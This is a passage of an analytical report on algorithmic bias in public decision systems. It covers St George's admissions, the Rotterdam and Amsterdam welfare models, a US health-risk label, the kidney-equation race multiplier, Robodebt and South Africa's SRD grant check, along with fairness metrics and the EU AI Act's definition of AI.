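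Franglen wrote the model by hand, but he chose its weights to reproduce past decisions, much as a learning algorithm trained on those decisions would have done. Dawes would have recognized it as a model of the judges. The medical journal editorial *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) stressed that the panel was already biased and that the program only reproduced that bias.

A program that copied a biased panel perfectly would have matched it 100 percent of the time, so the close match with the panel was not evidence of fairness, though it probably reassured people. The match was also too crude a measure for the penalties to stand out. They may have denied interviews to up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants each year, or 3 percent, while the program and the panel disagreed about 5 to 10 percent of applicants.

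### Why nobody at the school stopped it

Staff had several chances to find the penalties. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum, internal reviewers later noticed rules about names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured them that these came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. Younge (1995) reported in *Figure it out* that the school later said it had no idea the program included race and that nobody had raised the point in any review. The last two accounts can't both be right, but neither describes a review that led anyone to remove the penalties.

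In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator who ran the program, told his manager that it discriminated. According to an internal memo that Collier quotes, the manager told him to keep the matter confidential, partly so that Collier wouldn't hear of it. Lowry and Macpherson report that the investigators criticized many staff for not knowing what the program contained, and those who did know for not reporting it. The second criticism seems a little unfair to Evans, who had told his manager.

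Collier had meanwhile written four letters to the dean asking how the school chose its students. The dean told him that he wouldn't understand the computer program. Then Collier happened to pass an open office where Evans was entering applications, noticed questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen, and asked Evans to change the answers. In December 1986, by Lowry and Macpherson's account, Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, alerted the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race discrimination law.

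Collier therefore found the bias by experiment, without reading any code. He changed one fact and checked whether the score moved, which is the test Kleinberg and colleagues recommend for opaque models. Readability still helped him, because the screen named the two entries in plain English and he knew what to change. It helped the investigators even more, because the program contained definite penalties that they could show to be discriminatory. Doctors had long suspected that medical schools discriminated, but nobody could inspect a human selector's thinking for a specific penalty like the program's 15 points.

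The commission found that the school had broken the law. According to Hansard (1988), the record of the British parliament, the school accepted that the allegations were proven and revised its admissions procedures. It also scrapped the program and offered places to three people it had rejected.

An audit of who got in would probably have missed this. About 12 percent of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster, another London school. Younge explains that many applicants whom the program had marked down got the grades they needed and entered through *clearing*, which fills places left over after exam results come out. Clearing accounted for 37 percent of the school's non-Caucasian entrants and 11 percent of its Caucasian entrants. A useful audit would have compared how often equally qualified applicants from each group got an interview. The school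 couldn't easily do that, because application forms did not record ethnicity. The commission recommended adding a question about it.

### Rotterdam's 500 trees

Rotterdam's fraud model was much harder to read. The Dutch city used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. Sometimes officials only checked documents, but in other cases they visited people's homes and reportedly counted their toothbrushes. The model had 315 features, including caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance, and pooled 500 decision trees with up to nine questions each. A single question, such as whether the recipient is a woman, is easy to understand, but nobody could work out by reading up to 4,500 of them whether being a woman raises the score.

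Lighthouse Reports, an investigative news organization, spent nearly two years getting the materials it needed. It asked dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam gave it this much access. The city first released the source code, a list of the model's features and their importance, and its own evaluations. Later it handed over the finished model. Rotterdam refused to share the training data for privacy reasons, but it sent a web page with charts of each feature, and the page's source code accidentally included the real data. The records had no names, phone numbers or postcodes.

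The list of features was reason enough for suspicion, because about 20 of them concerned language, which in the Netherlands can be a proxy for ethnicity. But a list can't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score, or by how much. To measure that, the journalists made two copies of the training data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. They did the same for every other feature, and also changed several features together. They counted a person as flagged if the score was above the cut-off for the riskiest tenth of the original data.

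| Change made to everyone's record | How many times as often the model flagged people |
|---|---|
| From strong to poor Dutch | 2.2 |
| From male to female | 1.25 |
| From a single Dutch man to a migrant mother | More than 5 |

Comparing real groups gave different results from changing the records. Parents were over-represented among flagged people by a factor of almost 1.7. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was 1.09, so most of the difference came from features correlated with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

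With sex it was the other way round. Real women scored on average 0.01 higher than real men, on a scale from 0 to 1, but changing only a person's sex made a difference of nearly 0.02. Other features partly hid the effect. In an artificial dataset that the journalists built to resemble the real one, the model flagged men slightly more often than women, even though changing a man's recorded sex to female raised his score. Someone who only counted flagged men and women in that dataset might have concluded that the model favored women.

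Age was by far the most important feature, and young people got higher scores. A reader could have learned from the trees that the model treated youth as a sign of fraud, but not that the training data included too few young people. People under 27 made up about 7 percent of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so representative data would have included about 880 of them, but there were only 52. An EBM could at least have given a hint of this, because its curve for age would probably have varied a lot between samples of the data at ages with so few people.

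The way Rotterdam had chosen people for past investigations could also bias the model. The city picked some at random, but it investigated others because of anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at a particular group, such as all young men on welfare in one neighborhood. If tips uncover fraud more often than campaigns do, and women are more often the subject of tips, the model would learn to associate women with fraud even if men cheat just as much. The label "fraud", which also covered honest mistakes, applied to about half the people in the training data, compared with 21 percent of those the city had picked at random.

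Rotterdam withheld the labels, so Lighthouse Reports could not check whether people with high scores had broken the rules more often. Its experiments prove that the model treated people differently because of their language and sex, but don't measure how much of that difference was mistaken. The city's own evaluation suggests that the model's accuracy did little to justify the difference, since the model found fraud only 50 percent more often than random selection.

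The city's code included a script to test whether the model flagged people of a certain sex, age, district or relationship status too often. Rotterdam confirmed that it never used the script. It says that other internal tests found similar bias, that it changed the features four times, and that it suspended the model in 2021 because it could not remove the bias. Insiders had therefore found the problem before the journalists received the model in 2022, but the people under investigation had no way to know about it.

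### A sensible model with the wrong label

American health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial models to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used models. They had its inputs and scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' later medical records. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the program automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider the program for patients above the 55th.

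Several ordinary checks would have found nothing wrong with this model. Race was not one of its features. Black patients had slightly higher scores than White patients on average, at the 52nd percentile compared with the 50th. Black patients made up 12 percent of the patients and 18 percent of the people in the program. The model also predicted patients' costs about equally well for both groups.

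Obermeyer and colleagues asked instead whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

The bias came from the label the model was trained to predict, which was health care costs. The model's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, but hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less. Across the sample, Black patients had 58 percent more chronic conditions than White patients, but their care cost only 12 percent more. They made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits, which suggests they had more trouble getting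 routine care.

A readable model with the same label would have had the same problem. An EBM that predicted costs from diagnoses, drugs and past hospital visits would probably show that diabetes raises costs, that heart failure raises them more, and that each hospital stay adds to the total. A doctor would find all of that reasonable. Doctors reading the pneumonia model could question its strange rule about asthma, but here every curve could look right while the total was too low for Black patients. To find the fault, a reader would have to check the design documents for what the model predicts and look outside the model for who gets less care than they need.

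Obermeyer and colleagues give two very different estimates of what a correction would do. In the first, they simulated a program without the disparity by replacing the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients getting automatic help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The increase measures the size of the bias rather than the effect of a new label alone, because the simulation used race to decide whom to swap.

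For the second, they kept the features and trained new models on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Changing one column of the training data therefore nearly doubled their share, without making the model any easier or harder to read.

The model's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. That is a large improvement for a single change, but it depends on a good measure of illness. Diagnoses also come from doctors, so people who rarely see one have fewer recorded conditions. If Black patients see doctors less often,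 even the corrected label understates their needs.

### Rules that anyone can read and few can interpret

A proxy can be hard to recognize even in a one-line rule. Dutch insurers charged some drivers more if their apartment number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C, according to Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius. The rule is easy to follow, but a reader can't tell whether it raises prices mostly for immigrants, or for poor people, without knowing who lives in apartments with such numbers. An insurer that doesn't record ethnicity may not know either.

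Someone who wanted to discriminate could do so with a rule that never mentions race. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a company that discovers that 90 percent of the people who drive a certain car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. The company could turn away everyone who meets these three conditions. Each condition would look harmless, even if the company published the whole rule.

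Reading the logic is still the easiest way to find an explicit penalty, and for a short score it takes minutes. It also produces evidence that the people who wrote the penalty can't easily dismiss. To find proxies, the reader needs both the model and data on who has each feature. To find a bad label, she needs an independent measure of what the label was supposed to record, as Obermeyer and colleagues had. To find people missing from the training data, she has to compare that data with the population. If an organization publishes its logic but keeps its data secret, outsiders can check only for explicit penalties.

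A model can be unfair even if a reader finds no penalty against any group in its logic. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that an auditor who finds a gap between groups hasn't shown that the model caused it.

### Whether people notice

Even when a model's reasons point to a bias, someone has to notice it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether 457 hospital clinicians would. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some patients they also saw a model's predictions, and some of the models were deliberately biased. One gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia whatever their condition. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps that marked the parts of the chest X-ray behind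 each prediction.

| What the clinicians saw | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points. Heat maps recovered only about two of those points, and even that could be due to chance. The uncertainty range is from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit, but heat maps probably don't protect clinicians from most of the harm.

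Heat maps are post hoc explanations, and they may be a bad test of whether seeing a model's reasons helps reveal bias. A map can show that a patient's bones influenced a model's output, but the doctor has to guess that the model was using them to estimate age. A written rule such as "Age 80 or over: add 4 points to pneumonia" would be much easier to question.

The explanation itself can also fail to show a bias. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image models to rely on planted cues that had nothing to do with the right answer. They then tested three kinds of explanation: those that mark the important parts of the image, those that measure how far the model relies on a named concept, and those that find the training examples that most influenced a prediction. None reliably exposed a cue that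 the user didn't already suspect, and they did worst with cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Explanations that mark parts of the image could also suggest that a model used a planted cue when it didn't.

Both experiments used images, where even the features have no clear meaning. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) used named features to compare direct bias, which came from a protected feature, with indirect bias, which came through a proxy. Explanations helped people recognize the direct bias but not the indirect bias, and in both cases made them more likely to agree with the biased predictions. Telling people about the model's bias and the link between the proxy and the protected feature helped them recognize the indirect bias and make fairer decisions.

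This fits the three real cases well. Collier saw the words for sex and ethnicity on a screen and knew at once what to try, but nobody would learn from a list of medical costs that Black patients were missing out on care. An easy improvement would therefore be to publish each feature's correlation with group membership next to its weight.

But an explanation of one prediction doesn't show a model's full logic. None of these experiments gave people a whole points score or a full set of curves and asked them to find a hidden bias. An experiment on house prices did show people a readable model's full logic, but it tested whether they noticed large mistakes, not unfair treatment. A study of bias detection could give most of its welfare officers a model with a known fault, such as an explicit penalty, a proxy, a biased label or a missing age group, and give a few a fair model to count false alarms.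 Some officers would read a points score, some would get post hoc explanations of an opaque model, and others would run altered cases or compare results by group. If 40 percent of the officers noticed a fault with one method and 60 percent with another, about 95 people per method would usually be enough to detect the difference.

Some newer evidence suggests that people notice bias more readily in a system's results than in its inputs. In experiments that Cheng Chen, S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues published in *Media Psychology* in 2025, people looked at sample photographs from the training data of a system that recognizes facial expressions. In one version, most of the happy faces were white and most of the unhappy ones were Black. Most participants didn't notice, although Black participants were more likely to. People were much more likely to call the system biased once they saw it misread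 the faces of one group.

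## Whether known bias gets corrected

People don't always fix a model after learning that it is biased. At St George's, an administrator reported the program's penalties in 1984, and the school went on using it for at least two more years. Amsterdam tested a welfare model called Smart Check for bias before using it on any applicant, found some, and retrained the model to try to remove it.

### A model built for inspection

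In Amsterdam, a caseworker screens every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records, call the applicant to a meeting or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted an algorithm to do the screening so that investigators would investigate fewer people and find errors more often. It estimated that this would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

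Smart Check was an EBM with 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. The model didn't decide who got benefits. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register (a public list of government algorithms), one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

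The city was also unusually open with outsiders. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the journalists asked for the code and documents in early 2023. They had fought for more than a year to get such material elsewhere, but Amsterdam complied at once. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood.

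### Four measures of bias

Those totals sort applications into four kinds. A *true positive* is an application that the model flagged and that did warrant investigation, and a *false positive* is one that it flagged by mistake. A *false negative* warranted investigation but the model missed it, and a *true negative* is one that the model rightly left alone. For every 100 applicants in each group, the percentages that Lighthouse Reports published for the original model imply roughly these numbers:

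| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | 35 | 21 |
| False positives (FP) | 18 | 14 |
| False negatives (FN) | 24 | 26 |
| True negatives (TN) | 23 | 39 |

There are several ways to turn these numbers into a measure of bias, and they disagree about which group the model treated worse:

| Measure | What it asks | Formula | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
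| Flag rate | What share of applicants does the model flag? | (TP + FP) / everyone | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | What share of its flags are mistakes? | FP / (TP + FP) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | What share of all applicants does it flag by mistake? | FP / everyone | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | What share of applicants who don't warrant investigation does it flag? | FP / (FP + TN) | 43.88% | 25.86% |

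Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the model flagged 44 percent of those who were non-Dutch and 26 percent of those who were Dutch. By that measure it was clearly biased against non-Dutch people. But an investigator who looked only at the flagged applications would have found more mistakes among the Dutch applicants, and might have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people.

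All four measures depend on the label, which reflects staff judgments about which applications warranted investigation. The city admitted that these judgments were partly subjective. If staff were too ready to suspect non-Dutch applicants, some of the 35 true positives were really false positives, and the bias was worse than the table shows.

Amsterdam decided to equalize the false positive share across groups because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

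### Reweighting the training data

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30 percent more often than Dutch ones, and men 14 percent more often than women. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city found these differences by counting the wrongly flagged applicants, although its analysts could have plotted every curve in the model.

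It made the same count for its caseworkers, which few organizations do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

An EBM's designers can redraw its curves by hand, but Amsterdam retrained the model on reweighted data. Suppose the training data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 45 of whom warranted investigation, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of whom did. Overall, 52.5 percent warranted investigation. A common way to reweight such data is to make each group match that overall figure:

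| | People | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, warranted investigation | 45 | 1.17 | 52.5 |
| Western, did not | 55 | 0.86 | 47.5 |
| Non-Western, warranted investigation | 60 | 0.88 | 52.5 |
| Non-Western, did not | 40 | 1.19 | 47.5 |

In the weighted data, nationality does not predict who warrants investigation. A feature that is useful only as a proxy for nationality therefore no longer improves the model's predictions, and its learned curve is flat. A feature that is also related to real errors keeps some of its effect.

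After Amsterdam's reweighting, the false positive share was almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests the model was 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting increased the bias against full-time parents, whom the original model had already been more likely to flag wrongly than people without children. The city hadn't noticed because it hadn't tested for bias against parents.

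### Why equalizing one measure unsettles another

Reweighting also widened the gap in the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are mistaken. To see why, suppose that out of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, the city had stopped flagging four it had flagged wrongly and four it had flagged rightly. The false positive share for non-Dutch applicants would fall from 18 to 14 percent, the same as for Dutch ones. But their false discovery rate would also fall, from 34 percent (18 of 53 flags) to 31 percent (14 of 45). The rate for Dutch applicants would still be 40 percent, so the gap would grow from about 6 points to 9.

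The false positive rate would also remain unequal. Of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, 41 did not warrant investigation, compared with 53 of every 100 Dutch applicants. Fourteen wrong flags per 100 applicants in each group would therefore give a false positive rate of 34 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 26 percent for Dutch applicants.

The general problem comes from that difference between the groups. If p is the share of a group that warrants investigation, the definitions imply that

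flag rate = false positive rate × (1 − p) / false discovery rate

Suppose a model has a false positive rate of 30 percent and a false discovery rate of 40 percent for both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It must then flag about 30 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 40 percent of the Dutch ones, although a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants warrant investigation. Whenever the share who warrant investigation differs between groups and the model makes any wrong flags, at least one of the false positive rate, the false discovery rate and the share flagged must also differ.

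Better data could let a model make fewer mistakes about everyone, and all the gaps between groups could shrink together. Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another is therefore too strong. But a city that only shifts mistakes from one group to another will quickly run into this trade-off, and it will have to make its own judgment about which inequality matters most.

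### The bias changes direction

In the spring and summer of 2023, Amsterdam tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

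The excess of flags probably came from a cut-off that was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half the training cases had warranted investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags but might not have removed the new bias, which Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain.

Chance may account for some of the 22 percent difference. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged one applicant in ten. It would then have wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. Chance typically shifts such a difference by about 12 people, so a gap of 16 would be weak evidence of bias. If the model wrongly flagged three in ten, the gap would be 48 people, which is unlikely to be chance alone. Either way, a bias test on old applications did not predict what happened with new ones.

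The project's manager wanted another twelve months to refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with so much bias. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

Openness let outsiders confirm the city's account of the original bias and the reweighting, and find the bias against parents that the city's own tests had missed. Openness also revealed the caseworkers' bias, which nobody had measured before. But Amsterdam then went back to the caseworkers, and according to Pulitzer Center it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry doesn't explain why the city stopped, and it still describes the model as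 treating most groups more equally than the existing process and judging applications better than staff do.

### A multiplier for Black patients

Amsterdam took a few months to act on its pilot's findings, while American medicine took much longer to remove one number from a formula that doctors could look up in textbooks.

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. The less the kidneys clear, the more stays in the blood. In 2009 Andrew Levey and colleagues published an equation that became standard. For a man whose creatinine, in milligrams per deciliter, is above 0.9, it is

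estimate = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

A 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6 has an estimated kidney function of about 18 if his doctor records him as white. If his doctor records him as Black, the estimate is 18 × 1.159, or 20.9. Patients in the United States start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimate falls to 20 or below, so the man can start now if he is recorded as white but has to get sicker first if he is recorded as Black.

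How much longer he waits depends on how fast his kidneys are failing. His estimate without the multiplier has to fall from 20 to 17.3 before the adjusted figure reaches 20. That takes about 11 months if he loses 3 points a year and about 22 months if he loses 1.5.

The equation's race multiplier came from studies in which Black participants had, on average, better measured kidney function than other participants with the same creatinine. Doctors often attributed this difference to Black people having more muscle, but the evidence for that was thin. Levey and colleagues had included a race multiplier of about 1.2 in an earlier equation in 1999, so some version of it remained in use for 22 years.

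Medical students and doctors campaigned against the race multiplier in kidney function estimates, hospital by hospital. Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston stopped using it in 2017, and several others followed. In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force, and in September 2021 it recommended a new equation without race. The next year, the network that runs American organ transplants banned race-based estimates from its waiting list.

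Changing the formula didn't restore the waiting time that patients had already lost. From January 2023, the network therefore required hospitals to identify Black patients whose waiting time should have started earlier and credit them with the missing time. By March 2024, more than 14,300 people had gained an average of two years, and more than 2,800 of them had received a transplant, the Associated Press reported. The credit helped these patients but disadvantaged others on the list, because it didn't increase the number of kidneys available.

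### What the new equation gets wrong

Lesley Inker and colleagues developed the new equation and compared it with the old one in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. They checked each against direct measurements of kidney function. The median errors, in the same units as the threshold of 20, were:

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
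| 2009, with the multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting only the multiplier would have nearly doubled the typical error for Black patients. Refitting the whole equation avoided that but made the equation less accurate for everyone else. The refit widened the gap between the groups' errors from 3.2 points to 7.5, so it increased group bias in the purely statistical sense.

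The direction of an error matters as well as its size. An estimate that is too high can keep a patient off the transplant list, while one that is too low can lead a doctor to withhold a drug or prescribe too small a dose. The risk of too high an estimate fell mostly on Black patients under the old equation and falls on other patients under the new one. The task force also had reasons that measuring errors cannot settle: race is a poor stand-in for muscle, and there was no right way to apply the old equation to a patient with one Black parent.

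Better data reduce the conflict. Inker and colleagues found that equations that also use cystatin C, another substance in the blood, were more accurate and had smaller differences between the groups. The task force recommended that hospitals measure cystatin C more often. Most patients had never had it measured, and the multiplier had partly made up for the missing data.

### Dividing a year's income by 26

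Simple written rules can also do great harm without mentioning race or sex. Australia pays welfare benefits every two weeks, in amounts that depend on what the recipient earned in that period, but the tax office often knows only the recipient's annual earnings. Under a scheme that began in 2015 and became known as Robodebt, the government divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every two-week period, unless the recipient could prove otherwise.

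Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 every two weeks for half the year, then loses her job and gets a benefit of A$550 every two weeks for the other half. She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 per fortnight. If the benefit falls by 60 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the rule implies that each benefit payment should have been A$510 lower. The government bills her 13 × A$510, or A$6,630, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

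The calculation behind Australia's Robodebt scheme was easy to check, and government lawyers saw the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 they advised that calculating debts from averaged income didn't fit the law, which required actual earnings in each period. The government went ahead anyway. It stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, when it conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt calculated this way was invalid. By then it had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal." In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

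### Every deposit counts as income

South Africa uses an equally short rule for its Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 (about $23) a month to adults with almost no income. Each month, banks add up all the money that went into an applicant's account and tell the social security agency whether the total was more than R624. If it was, the applicant gets no grant.

May (2026), in *Digital Profiteers (Part One)*, quotes an agency official who said the chance of error was small because the program only adds up deposits. But a deposit isn't always income, so the program can misjudge someone's income even if it adds correctly. Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother, lost her grant in January 2023 after someone gave her R1,000 towards her own mother's burial. The program would also count a loan, or money someone was holding for a neighbor, as income.

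The agency also looks applicants up in government databases of taxpayers, students and unemployment insurance. Some of this information was as much as 18 months old. Researchers had warned the government in 2021 that outdated records might cause it to reject 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. If the banks' information conflicted with the databases, the agency went with the banks' information. Applicants could appeal, but the regulations barred them from submitting new evidence, so Sibya had no way to show what the R1,000 was for.

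In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled against the government in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The National Treasury had argued that no other method could prove people's income as reliably as the automated bank check. Judge Leonard Twala (2025) accepted that such a large scheme needs protection against fraud, but he found the check unfair and unreasonable, and agreed with critics who called it a "blunt instrument." He ruled that it violated the constitutional rights to equality and social assistance.

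Twala then redefined "income", the part of the rule that had caused the problem, as money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, which excludes a gift for a burial. He also struck down the database checks, ordered the agency to accept applications at its offices as well as online, and allowed new evidence on appeal, a change the government had already conceded was necessary.

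None of this has taken effect, because the government's appeal suspended the order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on August 25, 2026, but had not ruled by November 25, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About 8 million people receive the grant, but the government has estimated that 18.3 million people of working age have incomes below the limit.

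The Australian and South African rules both produce errors for people whose money comes in irregularly. Many people who need welfare are in that position, so the errors fall mostly on those the benefits are meant to help.

### Rules that the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act would probably not have covered either the Australian or the South African rule. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce an output. Recital 12, an explanatory note in the Act, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations." People wrote both rules in full, and computers only did the arithmetic. Wits University's article on the South African case, *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), therefore uses "AI" for something that European law might not count as AI.

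But the exclusion is narrower than it sounds. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) say the Act covers expert systems. It would cover a medical program like MYCIN, which has hundreds of hand-written rules, but exclude a single formula. The guidelines don't give a precise boundary between the two, and they aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

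Learned models can also fall outside the definition of AI, because the European Commission's guidelines exclude some uses of well-established methods such as logistic regression. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that a regression that decides who gets welfare should clearly count as AI, and that it makes no sense to exempt a method because people have used it for years. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), written by lawyers about an earlier version, found no obvious logic in which examples were included and which were excluded.

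Amsterdam's EBM, with its bias tests and published documents, would count as an AI system, and because it helped decide who got welfare, it would fall into one of the Act's high-risk categories. A city that replaced it with a hand-written checklist of the same 15 features could probably avoid the duties attached to that category, even if the checklist made worse mistakes. Other laws would still apply, including equality law and the right to an explanation that CK won in her case about a phone contract. But governments would have a reason to prefer hand-written rules regardless of whether they are fair. A law that covered every automated decision about benefits, whether the rules were written by hand or learned from data, would remove that incentive.

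### Evidence, standing and authority

Readable logic helped people correct these rules. Lawyers could show that Robodebt was unlawful without statistics, by comparing one line of arithmetic with the statute. Twala could fix the meaning of "income" in one sentence. But the rules had been readable for years while the harm continued. An American health-risk model improved greatly when its maker changed the label it was trained to predict, even though its logic was no easier to read afterwards.

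Correction depended partly on evidence of what the rule got wrong. Amsterdam had this evidence because staff rechecked flagged applications and the city could sort the results by nationality. Kidney researchers could measure kidney function directly. In South Africa, when people complained about the bank check, technicians looked for mistakes in the program, but this could not show that the rule itself was wrong. To show that, 79 people had to describe their experiences to the High Court.

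At the appeal hearing, the organizations that brought the case said that the databases wrongly excluded people 33 percent of the time and that 99 percent of applicants' appeals failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). Because these appeals exclude new evidence, a high failure rate is expected even when the first decisions were wrong.

The people affected also need a way to object that officials must answer. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a group of 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others, who persuaded the city to drop age and several other features from its model. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment should end, partly because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued it. People with Robodebt bills could appeal to a tribunal, and in March 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled that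 averaged income didn't prove a debt. The government accepted the result in that case and didn't appeal, but it kept sending bills to other people.

Carney had the authority to cancel one person's debt but not to stop the scheme. Groot Wassink could end Smart Check with a single announcement, and the transplant network could require every hospital in the country to change its formula. The South African High Court also had authority over the whole scheme, but its order has been suspended since the government appealed, and the agency has kept using the banks. Its current contracts with six of them began five weeks after the ruling, run until July 2027, and also cover checks on old-age, disability and child support grants.

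Money probably explains much of the difference in speed. Smart Check had cost Amsterdam about half a million euros, and stopping it required no further spending. In South Africa, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that one of the appeal judges asked whether the state should make applicants who can't afford a phone use a website. Responding to the case as a whole, the Treasury said that expanding the grant as the High Court ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year.

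## Whether an open process earns trust

Amsterdam was more open about Smart Check than most governments are about their models, but its Participation Council still wanted the experiment to end. Supporters of readable models often expect people to trust a process they can inspect. The council's reaction doesn't refute this, because the model turned out to be biased and the council may have been right to distrust it. Anyone testing whether openness produces trust first has to decide what to measure.

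*Stated trust* is what people say in a survey about how fair, accurate or reliable a model is. *Reliance* is how far they follow its output. Reliance is *appropriate* when they follow good outputs and reject bad ones. Suppose a model makes a yes-or-no diagnosis for 100 patients and gets 80 right, and two doctors use it:

| | Good outputs followed (of 80) | Bad outputs followed (of 20) | Total followed | Doctor's correct diagnoses |
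|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 78 | 18 | 96 | 80 |
| Second doctor | 70 | 5 | 75 | 85 |

The second doctor relies on the model much less and makes better decisions. If a hospital explained the model and its doctors became more like the first doctor, the explanation would probably look successful in a survey.

### What people say they trust

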